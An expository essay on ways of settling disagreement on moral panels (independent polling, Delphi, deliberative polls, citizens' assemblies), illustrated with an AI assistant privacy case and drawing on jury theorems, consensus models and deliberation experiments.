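# Deliberation versus independent polling for settling splits on moral panels

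## Four ways to question a divided moral panel

A moral panel is a group of people asked to judge what is right or permissible in particular cases or policies. On hospital ethics committees, for example, doctors, nurses and lay members advise on questions such as whether to continue treating a patient who can no longer speak for herself. Trial juries do something similar when they have to decide whether a defendant behaved as a reasonable person would. Governments have chosen citizens by lot to advise on abortion and on gene technology in food. AI companies have begun to ask outsiders how an assistant should behave in hard cases.

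Members of a moral panel often disagree. The panel is split when their verdicts differ too much for the convener to report a single answer. The convener can then let the members talk, or at least exchange views through an intermediary, in the hope that they come closer together. Or the convener can question them separately and report the spread of their verdicts. Narrowing is any fall in that spread, whatever its cause. It may well count as success for a committee with a close deadline, but a panel can also converge on a mistake, so judging whether the narrower verdict is better requires separate evidence.

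### A hidden diagnosis

An elderly man has hidden a serious diagnosis from his family. His daughter writes to the AI assistant that handles his messages and asks whether he is ill. The convener puts the case to twelve panelists, who each rate it from 0 (tell her) to 10 (keep the secret). Their ratings, in ascending order, are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10.

The mean is 5.67. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, is 3.1. The largest possible on this scale is 5, which occurs when half the panel is at each end. Seven panelists lean toward secrecy and five toward telling, and nobody chose 4 or 5. A convener who announced that the panel was "slightly in favor of secrecy" would therefore be reporting an opinion that at most one of the twelve holds.

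Both camps have reasons for their view. One can point out that the man is an adult, the illness is his, and the assistant works for him. The other can point out that the daughter may have to look after him and has asked a direct question.

### Where the procedures come from

Questioning people separately is an ordinary survey and has no particular inventor, unlike the other three procedures. Delphi, a method of repeated anonymous questionnaires, comes from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that did much of its early work for the US Air Force. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces it to logicians and mathematicians there who tested the predictive abilities of expert groups in the early 1950s. Norman Dalkey, one of the method's inventors, dates its distinctive feature, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, to 1953 in *The Delphi Method* (1969).

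Ned Crosby, an American political scientist, conceived the citizens' jury in 1971 while writing a dissertation on social ethics. According to the Jefferson Center, which he later founded, he wanted more "reason and empathy" in public discussion. The eulogy *Peter C. Dienel* dates the first citizens' jury to 1974 and the first "planning cell", a similar German design by Dienel, to 1971. Larger citizens' assemblies followed in Canada in 2004. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, proposed the deliberative poll in the *Atlantic Monthly* in August 1988, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation.

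| Procedure | What members see of one another | Is the last verdict private? | Does the convener seek agreement? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent elicitation | Nothing | Yes | No | A distribution |
| Delphi | Anonymous summaries of answers and reasons | Yes | In many studies | A revised distribution |
| Deliberative poll | One another, in discussion | Yes | No | Distributions from before and after |
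| Citizens' assembly | One another, over days or months | Depends on the ballot | Often | A recommendation with a vote |

### Independent elicitation

The convener sends the same written case to all twelve panelists and asks each for a rating, perhaps with a reason. No panelist learns the others' answers until everyone has replied. There is no meeting and no second round. The convener then publishes the twelve ratings, the 7 to 5 split and any reasons the panelists gave.

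Members cannot influence one another under this arrangement, but the convener can still influence them through wording. A text in which the man "conceals" his diagnosis may draw lower ratings than one in which he "keeps it private". Misunderstandings also go uncorrected. The panelist who gave a 1 might have assumed that the man could collapse any day, while the panelist who gave a 10 imagined a slow disease in its first year. These two may not disagree about secrecy, but neither can find this out.

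Delphi and the deliberative poll both begin by polling members independently. A convener who keeps those first answers can see the spread of independent views without running a separate survey. An assembly has no such baseline unless the convener surveys members before the first session.

### Delphi

*Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) describes a typical exercise that can be applied to the twelve panelists without much trouble. In the first round, panelists give their ratings independently. The organizers then calculate the median, here 6.5, and the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers and here runs from 2.5 to 8.5. Everyone receives these figures and may revise their rating. In later rounds, the organizers ask members whose ratings are far from the median to justify them. If nobody has revised, these are the panelists at 1, 2, 2, 9, 9 and 10. The organizers circulate an anonymous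 summary of the justifications, collect and circulate counterarguments, and ask for ratings again. A convener may not need many rounds, since *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that the spread in RAND's exercises shrank mainly between the first and second.

Each part of the design addresses a complaint about committees. Anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of the dominant individual, who talks most and sways the group without knowing more than the others. Controlled feedback cuts out what Dalkey calls noise, talk that serves the interests of the group or its members but does little to solve the problem. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median, so every member's opinion counts toward it and nobody has to give in.

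Delphi's founders gave differing accounts of whether the method seeks agreement. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, which Khodyakov (2023) lists as the first journal article on the method, describe its purpose as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. Four years later, Dalkey wrote that there was no particular attempt at unanimity and that a spread of opinion on the final round was the normal outcome. Many later studies have followed the first description, for instance by fixing in advance the share of the panel that must agree. A panelist who knows that the exercise ends when nine of twelve agree has a reason to change sides that has nothing to do with the daughter.

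Suppose that in round two the ten panelists farthest from the median each move one point toward it, while those at 6 and 7 stay put. The ratings become 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9. The standard deviation falls from 3.1 to 2.2, but the mean is still 5.67, and the split is still 7 to 5 because no panelist has changed sides. A convener who must tell the assistant what to do is no better off.

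It is also unclear whether Delphi suits moral verdicts. RAND's experiments used almanac questions, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965, whose answers the organizers could look up. Dalkey thought the method might extend to value judgments on the weak assumption that there is some "correct" judgment the group is trying to estimate. The median is then at least as close to the correct answer as half of the panel is, but this guarantees very little. If the correct rating for the hidden diagnosis were 2, the median of 6.5 would be off by 4.5 points and still be closer than the six panelists who gave 7 or more.

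Dalkey proposed three tests of the assumption. First, individual judgments should not be capricious, which one can check indirectly by whether the group's answers form a reasonable distribution, neither flat nor U-shaped. Second, answers should converge when members receive feedback. Third, two similar groups should reach similar judgments. The twelve panelists come close to failing the first test because their answers cluster at each end with a gap between. But we would also expect two clusters from people who have thought about the case and weigh loyalty and candor differently. The second test is more troublesome, because if members can converge out of a dislike of standing alone, convergence is poor evidence that there was a correct answer.

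### The deliberative poll

Twelve people are too few for a deliberative poll. *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), an OECD comparison of 289 public exercises, found that deliberative polls had 226 participants on average and ranged from 62 to 669. The twelve panelists would make up only one of the many small groups in such a poll.

The organizers first survey a random sample of the population and then invite its members to a weekend of discussion. Participants receive briefing materials setting out the arguments on each side. They talk in small groups under trained moderators and agree on questions, which they put to competing experts in plenary sessions. In the case of the hidden diagnosis, the experts might be a physician, a privacy lawyer and someone who has cared for a sick parent. At the end, each participant fills in the original questionnaire again.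 A panelist who has argued all weekend for telling the daughter can write 9 on the form without her group knowing.

*Deliberative polling* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2007) describes three questionnaires, given at the initial interview, on arrival and at the end of the weekend. Comparing the first with the third estimates the effect of the whole exercise, including whatever people read and discuss once they know they are going. Comparing the second with the third isolates the effect of the weekend. If a panelist answers 3 at the interview, 5 on arrival and 6 at the end, two of her three points of movement came before she met her group.

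The organizers of a deliberative poll publish how participants' opinions changed. They don't ask participants to agree, draft a joint statement or vote, and a final distribution as wide as the first would be a good result. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes a 2007 poll in Sofia on policy toward the Roma. Agreement that the Roma should live in separate neighborhoods fell from 43 to 21 percent, and agreement that the government should hire more Roma police officers rose from 32 to 56 percent. Opinion moved a long way on both questions, but the sample became less divided only on the first. On the second, it went from roughly two to one against the proposal to nearly an even split. A deliberative poll can change opinion without narrowing disagreement, and the reverse is also possible.

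Stanford University presents the changes in opinion as the conclusions the public would reach if people had the chance to become more informed and engaged. That reading assumes that information and argument caused the changes. Governments occasionally treat the final survey as a decision. In 2017, South Korea convened 471 citizens for three days to settle whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, and then followed their recommendation.

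### The citizens' assembly

An assembly is a group of citizens, drawn by lot to match the population, who must produce something together. The OECD found six full-scale cases, which averaged 90 members and almost 19 days of meetings over 47 weeks. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018, whose recommendations led to a referendum on the constitution's abortion clause, had 100 members. A citizens' jury goes through the same stages on a smaller scale. The Jefferson Center's version seats 12 to 24 people for three to six days, so the twelve panelists could form one.

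Panel members first hear from experts, interest groups and people with a stake in the matter, who present their views and answer questions. Members can also ask for further witnesses. They then deliberate with facilitators, weigh the options and write recommendations. Finally they vote, most often by majority, and they often attach a minority report of the losing opinions. The organizers choose between a secret ballot and a show of hands. Even when the ballot is secret, members vote after spending days hearing each other's views.

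Most assemblies push toward agreement to some degree. The OECD says in its principles of good practice that group deliberation "entails finding common ground". The consensus conference, a Danish format from 1987 for about 16 citizens, goes further by usually requiring members to reach consensus on their recommendations. Members also mark the points on which they all agree. Dienel's planning cell has no facilitators in its small groups, which makes it cheaper but, in the OECD's judgment, leaves more room for confident members to dominate.

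An assembly can also change the question. The OECD considers such bodies well suited to dilemmas about values and poorly suited to binary choices, and the convener's framing of the hidden diagnosis is close to binary. After three days the jurors might recommend, by 9 votes to 3, that the assistant decline to discuss the man's health with anyone, say openly that it is declining, and urge him to talk to his daughter. That vote would not show that the original 7 to 5 split had narrowed, because nobody rated this proposal in the first round. The jurors may have found a better answer than either camp offered, or they may have found a wording both camps could accept while still disagreeing about the daughter exactly as before. To find out which, the convener would need to have them rate the case again on the original scale.

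### Why the spread might fall

If the twelve do end up closer together than they began, several things could explain it, and more than one explanation can be true of the same panel. In 1967 Dalkey named three causes of convergence that were "clearly at work" in Delphi: social pressure, rethinking the problem and the transfer of information. He admitted that he could not yet tell how much each contributed. Research on face-to-face groups adds other causes.

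One possibility is that a member hears or thinks of an argument that convinces her her first verdict was wrong. The panelist at 2 may decide that an adult is entitled to choose who learns of his illness, and she would still think so if everyone else changed their minds.

New information, by contrast, changes a member's understanding of the case but not her principles. If a physician explains that the disease is hereditary and that the daughter needs a test, several of the high ratings may drop even though no member has changed her view of privacy.

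Conformity is movement toward other people's verdicts because they hold them, rather than because of the reasons they give. The panelist at 1 conforms by moving to 3 after reading that the median is 6.5, without reading any of the justifications.

Group polarization occurs when a group's average moves further in the direction it already leaned after discussion. The twelve lean slightly toward secrecy, with a mean of 5.67, so a mean of 7 after discussion would be an example. The spread would also shrink if most of the movement came from the five who wanted to tell the daughter.

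Facilitator influence is movement in panelists' views that comes from how the person or software running a discussion orders the speakers, sets the agenda and summarizes what they said. A facilitator who calls on the larger camp first, or whose summary leaves out the smaller camp's best argument, can unintentionally lead a panel to agree.

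## What theory says about agreement reached by talking

A convener who asks twelve people instead of one hopes that their mistakes will cancel out. If one panelist gives the father's privacy too much weight and another gives it too little, their average may be closer to the truth than either view. But mistakes cancel out only if they are unrelated, and when all twelve panelists lean the same way for the same reason, their average leans that way too.

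### What twelve opinions are worth

A panel's effective number of independent judges is the size of a panel with uncorrelated errors that would do equally well. It equals n/(1+(n−1)ρ), where n is the actual number of members and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two members. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each member's error has variance σ², the average of n uncorrelated errors has variance σ²/n, while the average of n errors with correlation ρ has variance σ²(1+(n−1)ρ)/n. With twelve members and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 12/4.3, or about 2.8. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

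Discussion will usually raise the correlation between members' errors, since members come away with the same facts and examples in mind. Suppose it rises to 0.6. The twelve members are then equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges. Discussion may also make each member more accurate, which can offset this loss. In this example, the two effects balance if discussion cuts the typical size of a member's error by about a quarter. If it cuts it by less, polling the members independently would have given a more accurate average.

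The classic result on majority verdicts between two options is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that all members have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that they are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the number of members increases from one odd number to the next, and it approaches certainty. If each member is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time with three members, 75 percent with 11 and 98 percent with 101.

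Questioning people separately guarantees that no member's verdict influences another's, but it does not make the verdicts independent in Condorcet's sense. They can still go wrong together, because all twelve members read the same text and bring much the same culture to it. A loaded word such as "conceals" affects all twelve ratings. The economist Franz Dietrich and the political theorist Kai Spiekermann (2012) regard this as normal. They call voter independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem than Condorcet's, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Shared circumstances limit how accurate a panel of any size can be. If wording and evidence mislead people in one case out of five and point them the right way in the other four, even an infinitely large panel gets one case in five wrong.

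Panel members' judgments are not perfectly independent even before discussion, because common influences already affect them. Discussion adds more of these influences, but it also gives each member more information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conjectures that discussion usually improves individual competence, but notes that it can also do harm when members pass on misleading evidence, copy one another in a cascade, or follow a bad opinion leader. The mathematics does not show whether discussion improves or reduces competence more often.

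### The missing answer key

Everything so far assumes there is a correct verdict. A jury trial has one, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not. People disagree about whether the daughter's question has one, and without a correct verdict nobody can count the panel's errors or estimate ρ.

Jury theorems require a correct answer, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it need not be a moral fact that holds whatever anyone believes. A norm that a society constructed for itself would also work, as long as the society constructed it before the panel met. The correct verdict cannot be defined as whatever this panel concludes after talking, because the panel could then never be wrong. In practice, the trouble often starts with an ambiguous question. "How should the assistant answer?" could mean what is right, what the father would want or what most users would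 tolerate, and a panelist could reasonably give the same answer a 3 on one reading and a 9 on another.

Adding members can also make a panel less reliable when they rate something on a scale. The encyclopedia reports a theorem by Michael Morreau that a group's median rating becomes more reliable with size only if each member's bias, the difference between her chance of rating too high and her chance of rating too low, is smaller than her chance of giving the correct rating. Suppose the correct rating for the hidden diagnosis is 2, and each panelist has a 20 percent chance of giving 2, a 20 percent chance of going lower and a 60 percent chance of going higher. The bias is 40 percentage points, which is more than the 20 percent chance of a correct rating, so a larger panel is more likely to get it wrong. Such biases are likely when the correct rating is near one end of the scale, because there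 is more room to err on one side.

A convener who does not want to claim that there is a correct answer can choose one of two other standards, and a smaller spread of opinion does not count as success under either. The first is what the population would think on reflection. Fishkin uses deliberative polls to explore something close to this: how opinions would change if people were more informed. But conveners can observe a population's reflective opinion only by running panels, so the main check is whether a second panel, drawn in the same way, reaches the same result. The second standard is the quality of the reasoning. Here the convener asks whether members' conclusions fit what they themselves say matters, and does not judge the conclusions themselves.

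### Convergence without reasons

In 1974, the American statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model of consensus that shows how a panel's opinions can move closer together even if members exchange only numbers. In each round, every member replaces her opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, including her own. The weights express how much she trusts or defers to each person.

If each of the twelve panelists moves halfway to the group's mean, the panelist at 1 goes to 3.33 and the one at 10 goes to 7.83. The standard deviation halves from 3.1 to about 1.6, while the mean stays at 5.67. The panel remains split 7 to 5 because nobody crosses the middle of the scale.

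But if the members do this twice more, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 and all twelve ratings lie between 5 and 6.3. Every member now narrowly favors the assistant keeping the secret, a view that at most one of them held at the start. The five who wanted the assistant to tell the daughter have changed sides without hearing any argument for doing so. A convener who saw only the first and last ratings would probably conclude that the discussion had been a great success.

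The result also depends heavily on the weights. Suppose everyone moves halfway toward the panelist at 10, perhaps because she is a retired judge. The standard deviation again halves to 1.6, but the mean rises to 7.8 and all twelve favor secrecy after one round. If they had deferred to the panelist at 1 instead, the spread would also have halved, but the panel would have moved toward telling the daughter.

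### Models in which talk carries information

Other models use arguments instead of numbers. Persuasive-arguments theory, which the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s, treats a person's verdict as the balance of the arguments she has in mind. Members of a group know different samples of a larger pool of arguments, and they share them in discussion. For example, three panelists might all know one argument for telling the daughter and one for secrecy, while each also knows another argument for secrecy that the other two have missed. Each starts with a balance of +1, or two arguments for secrecy minus one against. After they talk, all three know four arguments for secrecy and one against, so each has a balance of +3.

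This shift is group polarization, and it happens here without anyone conforming. Experiments are needed to measure how much real groups shift because of the arguments they hear and how much because members see where the others stand. Even if arguments cause the whole shift, it is an improvement only if the arguments members thought of were a fair sample of those available. For example, a panel in which no one has ever cared for a sick parent may become confident, through discussion, that secrecy is right.

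Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, model discussion as the sharing and absorbing of evidence before a majority vote. They identify three failures of voting without discussion. First, widely held evidence is overcounted. If all twelve panelists have read that the father asked for silence but only one knows that the disease is hereditary, the father's request influences twelve votes and the heredity only one. Second, everyone gets one vote, even if some members have much more evidence than others. Third, voting misses evidence that matters only in combination. One panelist may know that the disease is hereditary and another that the daughter is planning a child. Each fact may matter little to the panelist who knows it, but a member who knew both might change her verdict.

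Successful discussion mitigates all three. Dietrich and Spiekermann also find four exceptions in which discussion makes the majority less competent, each time because it increases the overcounting of widespread evidence. Incomplete sharing can easily do this. If one panelist tells everyone a vivid but unrepresentative story about her uncle while quieter members keep what they know to themselves, the story influences twelve votes instead of one. The model therefore favors discussions in which members share a good deal and no piece of evidence gets special treatment, even if some members share more than others.

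Huihui Ding and Marcus Pivato published a related game-theoretic model in 2021, which Dietrich and Spiekermann describe as the closest precursor of their own. In it, members disclose private information to persuade the others of their current view, and may change that view as they learn. This advocacy can bring out most of what a group knows, but only under certain conditions, including that there are neutral members whom the two camps are trying to win over. The twelve panelists may include too few neutral members, since none of them chose 4 or 5.

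This theory can apply to moral questions as well as factual ones. Duijf, who builds on Dietrich and Spiekermann's model, counts arguments, intuitions and personal experiences among the "evidences" that people exchange, and allows that the correct option may be correct only intersubjectively. This makes the model broad enough to cover the hidden diagnosis. It also means that the evidence can mislead in more ways, because bad intuitions spread as readily as bad statistics.

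Panelists may still disagree after sharing all their facts and arguments. If the panelists who gave ratings of 1 and 10 both keep their ratings once they know the same things, they weigh loyalty and candor differently. Discussion has then shown where they disagree without bringing them closer, and a convener who kept pressing them to agree would be asking one of them to misreport her view.

### Telling the causes apart

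DeGroot's panel and Dietrich and Spiekermann's panel could produce the same final ratings, so a convener can't tell from the spread alone which one a real panel resembles.

The easiest way to test whether agreement is real is to compare public and private verdicts. If members announce a 7 around the table and then write a 3 on an unsigned form, they agreed only in public. A private form that matches the announcement rules out going along to avoid embarrassment, but it doesn't rule out all conformity, because a panelist may still defer in private on the thought that so many others are unlikely to be wrong.

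A convener can also ask panelists for a second rating a month later. A panelist who only went along has little reason to keep the group's verdict once the group has gone home, while one who was convinced may remember the argument. But people forget good arguments, and they also stick to verdicts merely because they once defended them in front of others, so asking for reasons along with the second rating helps.

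Running several groups on the same case is more informative than running one. Suppose two panels of twelve both start with a mean of 5.67 and a standard deviation of 3.1. After discussion, one has a mean of 3 and the other a mean of 8, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each convener sees disagreement fall sharply. But the standard deviation of all 24 ratings is 2.7, only slightly lower than at the start, because most of the disagreement is now between the groups. Researchers call the fall in spread within a discussion group homogenization, and they can measure it in deliberative polls, which use many small groups.

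If good arguments available to both panels were driving the change, we would expect the panels to move in roughly the same direction. Divergence suggests that something particular to one panel's discussion mattered, such as who spoke first. It does not prove conformity, since one panel may have thought of an argument the other missed. The convener can check by giving each panel the other's arguments and seeing whether the gap closes.

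An experiment can separate the causes more directly by controlling what people see. Researchers would recruit several hundred people, have each rate the case alone, and randomly assign them to four groups before they rate it again. One group would see the distribution of other people's verdicts, another would see other people's reasons, a third would see both, and the fourth would see neither. The table gives invented figures for the standard deviation of each group's second ratings, assuming that the standard deviation of the first ratings was 3.1 in every group.

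| | Others' verdicts hidden | Others' verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Others' reasons hidden | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Others' reasons shown | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Among people who saw neither verdicts nor reasons from others, the spread narrowed by 0.1, which reflects second thoughts or chance. Compared with that group, the spread narrowed by a further 0.7 among people who saw only verdicts, 0.4 among those who saw only reasons, and 0.9 among those who saw both. Because 0.9 is less than the sum of the separate effects, 1.1, the two influences partly overlap. On these numbers, most of the narrowing would have occurred without any reasons.

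The design is hard to carry out. Anyone who reads "he is an adult and it is his illness" can guess which side the writer is on, so participants who see eight reasons for secrecy and three against have in effect seen a poll. Researchers can show equal numbers of reasons on both sides, though that may misrepresent what the panel said. People who see only verdicts may also imagine the reasons behind them, in which case some of the movement in the verdicts-only condition comes from thinking rather than conformity.

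### Agreement about the disagreement

Some theorists of deliberation think the spread of verdicts is the wrong thing to watch. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, hold that differences in values, beliefs and preferences are worth keeping, and that people who differ in these ways can still agree at a higher level. They call this meta-consensus and distinguish normative, epistemic and preference versions. The twelve panelists have normative meta-consensus if both camps accept that loyalty to the father and candor toward the daughter are legitimate concerns. They have epistemic meta-consensus if they find one another's factual beliefs credible, for instance about how soon the father will need care. They have preference meta-consensus if they agree on what the options are and how they relate to each other.

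Preference meta-consensus helps a panel settle a split by majority vote. Suppose the options are to keep the secret, to openly decline to discuss the man's health, or to tell the daughter. If everyone orders these from most to least secretive and judges them on that scale, nobody would rank the middle option last. Majority voting then has a stable winner, rather than a cycle in which each option loses to another.

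In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) add a second ideal, "inter-subjective rationality". Roughly, two people should agree on what to do about as much as they agree on what matters. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) turned this into a measure, the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after discussion, participants privately sort 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree" and rank a handful of options. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation for the statements and another for the options. The closer the two correlations are, the more consistent the pair.

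*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) applies the index to groups of language models and gives the formula in a simple form. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between a pair's two correlations. These are Spearman correlations, which equal 1 when two people rank things in the same order and −1 when their orders are reversed.

Suppose three panelists rank four statements by how much they agree with them. Ann's order, from most to least, is that an adult decides who learns of his illness, that an assistant works for its user, that the family will find out anyway, and that the daughter may have to care for him. Ben's order is the reverse, and Cleo's is Ann's with the last two swapped. They also rank three options. Ann puts secrecy first, declining openly second and telling third, and Ben does the reverse. Cleo starts with telling first, secrecy second and declining openly last,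 which is odd because she orders the statements almost as Ann does. During the discussion nobody changes their view of the statements, but Cleo moves to declining openly first, secrecy second and telling last.

| Pair | Statements | Options before | Options after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann and Cleo | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
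| Ben and Cleo | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The average gap falls from 0.867 to 0.2, and the index rises from −0.73 to 0.6. But the panel is no closer to a decision. Two of the three members favored telling the daughter before the discussion, and now all three have different first choices. The discussion failed by the standard of narrowing but did very well on the index, because Cleo's ranking now fits what she says she cares about.

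The index rises similarly in real groups. Niemeyer and colleagues report that it rose from −0.07 to 0.49 in a twelve-person citizens' jury about a road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland, and that it went up in 16 of their 19 forums. In a Swedish study, it rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only filled in the surveys.

Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity could not produce this pattern. People who give in to a majority would change their ranking of the options without changing what they think matters, and the index would fall. They concede that the index would rise if people conformed on both, but they still find pairs who disagree on both and have become more consistent. They add that participants fill in the surveys in private and gain nothing socially by conforming. These are reasonable arguments against simple conformity, but they don't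 rule out deference. If DeGroot's panelists averaged their views of the statements as well as of the options, everyone would end with identical rankings and the index would reach its maximum of 1. So a convener should look at the individual pairs as well as the total.

Random answers can also produce a high score. In *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, Veri (2026), one of the index's developers, simulated people who answered at random and found average scores of 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100. Two correlations near zero lie close together, so the standard formula treats them as consistent. Veri's simulation correlates statements with options across respondents instead of comparing pairs of people, so the figures may not carry over exactly. His corrected version brings random groups down to roughly zero but barely alters results from most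 of the real forums he rechecked, which makes changes in the index easier to trust than its level. In the Swiss city of Winterthur, for example, a rise from 0.22 to 0.54 becomes one from 0.22 to 0.52.

*Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) points out that the lists of statements must include every participant's considerations and options. If the survey about the hidden diagnosis had no statement about heredity, a panelist who changed her ranking because of heredity would wrongly look inconsistent.

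### Is agreement after discussion better evidence than a poll?

Those who answer yes draw on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, the American philosopher Joshua Cohen and Fishkin. The argument is roughly as follows, though none of the three puts it in exactly this form.

1. People's first answers to questions of policy or morals often rest on little information and little thought.
2. In a fair discussion, members have to offer reasons that the others could accept, and only the strength of the reasons moves anyone.
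3. Verdicts that come out of such a discussion therefore rest on more information, and on reasons that have survived objections.
4. If people who began far apart then agree, the best explanation is that the reasons favor the verdict they agree on.
5. So their agreement is better evidence of what is right, or of what the public would endorse on reflection, than a poll of first answers.

Fishkin's premise about first answers is the least controversial. But it supports informing people, and a convener can inform twelve panelists by post without letting them meet.

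The premise about fair discussion comes from Habermas and Cohen, who use it to describe an ideal. Habermas counts a norm as valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discourse. Cohen, writing in 1989, held that outcomes are legitimate only if they could be the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals, though he accepted that even an ideal deliberation might have to end in a vote. Both criteria concern what people could agree to under conditions that no committee fully meets. Anyone who claims the same standing for a real panel's agreement therefore has to show that its discussion came close enough to the ideal.

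Lynn Sanders, an American political scientist, doubted that people take part in real discussions as equals. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), she drew on studies of American juries, in which men and people of higher status talked more and were more likely to become foreperson. If listeners also give these members more credence, the result is domination, a shift of the group toward their initial views. In DeGroot's model, this means that the opinions of higher-status members get more weight. Sanders proposed that people should give testimony, telling their own story in their own way, before anyone asks them to look for common ground. Independent elicitation with a space for comments gives people some opportunity to do this.

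The American political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that a person can be included in a discussion without anyone taking her seriously. Norms of calm and orderly argument favor people who learned them at school or work, so Young wanted deliberation to include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling as well. Many deliberative democrats have since agreed. Bächtiger and co-authors (2010) describe a broader school of deliberative theory that admits rhetoric and storytelling and often relaxes the demand for sincerity. This broader approach makes discussion fairer, but makes it harder to claim that only the strength of the reasons moved people. A story about one neglected daughter may sway a panel because it reveals something the panel had overlooked, or only because it is vivid.

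Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, denies that agreement is evidence of good reasons. She argues that every consensus is the temporary result of a balance of power and leaves somebody out. She wants democratic politics to turn enemies into adversaries who accept each other's right to fight, and to keep the conflict in view. This is a reason for a moral panel to publish the 7 to 5 split. Dryzek and Niemeyer proposed meta-consensus partly to reconcile such pluralism with the search for agreement. On the hidden diagnosis it may well do so, since each camp can recognize the other's concern without giving up its own. It will help less where one camp thinks the other's values are illegitimate.

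A final problem is how much evidence each additional person's agreement adds. Philosophers who write about peer disagreement (disagreement between equally informed and equally capable people) mostly accept that other people's opinions are evidence. They disagree about what happens when those opinions depend on one another. Alvin Goldman proposed a test in 2001. Suppose one panelist has supported secrecy and a second then agrees. If the second would have agreed with the same probability whether or not secrecy was right, her agreement adds nothing, however sincere it is. If she would have agreed with probability 0.8 had secrecy been right and 0.4 had it been wrong, her agreement doubles the odds that it is right. A convener who thought secrecy was as likely right as wrong before she agreed should now think there is a two-in-three chance that it is right.

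Jennifer Lackey, another American philosopher, replied in 2013 that a person can depend on someone else for a belief without merely repeating it. The second panelist may have taken her verdict from the first but also checked it against what she knows, looked for objections and become ready to defend it. This is persuasive, and it fits Goldman's own test, since someone who checks is less likely to go along with a mistake. The convener still needs to know how many of the twelve checked. One way to find out is to give some panelists a deliberately weak argument for secrecy and others a good one, then compare how many in each group change their ratings.

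## Experiments in which people judge cases alone and then together

A simple way to find out how discussion affects moral verdicts is to collect them three times. People judge a case privately, discuss it in a small group that tries to agree on a verdict, and then judge it privately again.

Researchers in Argentina and Germany have run experiments in which people judge moral cases alone and then together. Their results differ on whether people still hold the group's view once they are alone again, the question that matters most to a convener.

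### Two live audiences

*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments with audiences at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and the 2017 TED conference in Vancouver. Speakers read out each case, and everyone had 30 seconds to write down, on scales from 0 to 10, how acceptable an action was and how confident they felt about that rating. People in neighboring rows then formed groups of three and discussed each case for up to two minutes. They wrote down a shared rating if all three could accept one, and an X if not. The speakers told them that they had nothing to gain or lose by agreeing. In Buenos Aires only, everyone then rated the cases privately a second time.

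The Buenos Aires audience judged four cases. In one, a brother and sister have sex once, using contraception, and keep it secret. In another, parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby because the noise would get the whole family killed. In a third, a couple ends a pregnancy in its 20th week in a country where this is legal.

In the fourth case, a laboratory has built an AI program that is indistinguishable from human intelligence, reports subjective states and appears to be self-aware. The laboratory's protocol is to delete the program every night and reboot it in a different version. One day the program says it is afraid and asks the researchers not to delete it, but they delete it as usual. The Vancouver audience judged this case too, along with one about a company that lets parents select embryos for height, eye color and intelligence.

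Most people found deleting the program acceptable. The median rating was 8 in both cities, and the mean was 6.6 in Buenos Aires and 7.2 in Vancouver. But every case divided the audience, and 34 to 56 percent of people, depending on the case, chose either 0 or 10.

Most groups nevertheless agreed. The sample sizes in one statistical test imply that about 73 percent of the discussions in Buenos Aires ended in a shared rating. Many people would probably expect less agreement. In *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions* (Niella and Hodges, 2020), pairs tried to agree face to face on how wrong something was, and other people imagined such conversations. The real pairs agreed more often than the people imagining them expected.

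### Who brings a group together

Groups whose members started far apart agreed less often. Navajas and colleagues compared two possible explanations of how the groups that did agree had managed it. Two groups of three from the hidden-diagnosis panel can illustrate the difference. One has ratings of 1, 9 and 10, and the other has 1, 6 and 10. If groups settle by majority, the first should agree more easily, because two members nearly agree already and the third can give in. If they settle through a mediator, the second should agree more easily, because the member at 6 can talk to both sides.

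In both cities, groups with someone in the middle agreed more often than lopsided groups. In Buenos Aires, though, this mattered much less than how far apart the two most extreme members were.

The member with the middle rating had the most influence on the shared rating, more than she would have had if the groups had averaged their opinions or weighted them by confidence. Groups agreed more often when she was very sure of her view, and less often when the member with the lowest rating was very sure of his. The confidence of the member with the highest rating mattered less, and in Vancouver it made no detectable difference.

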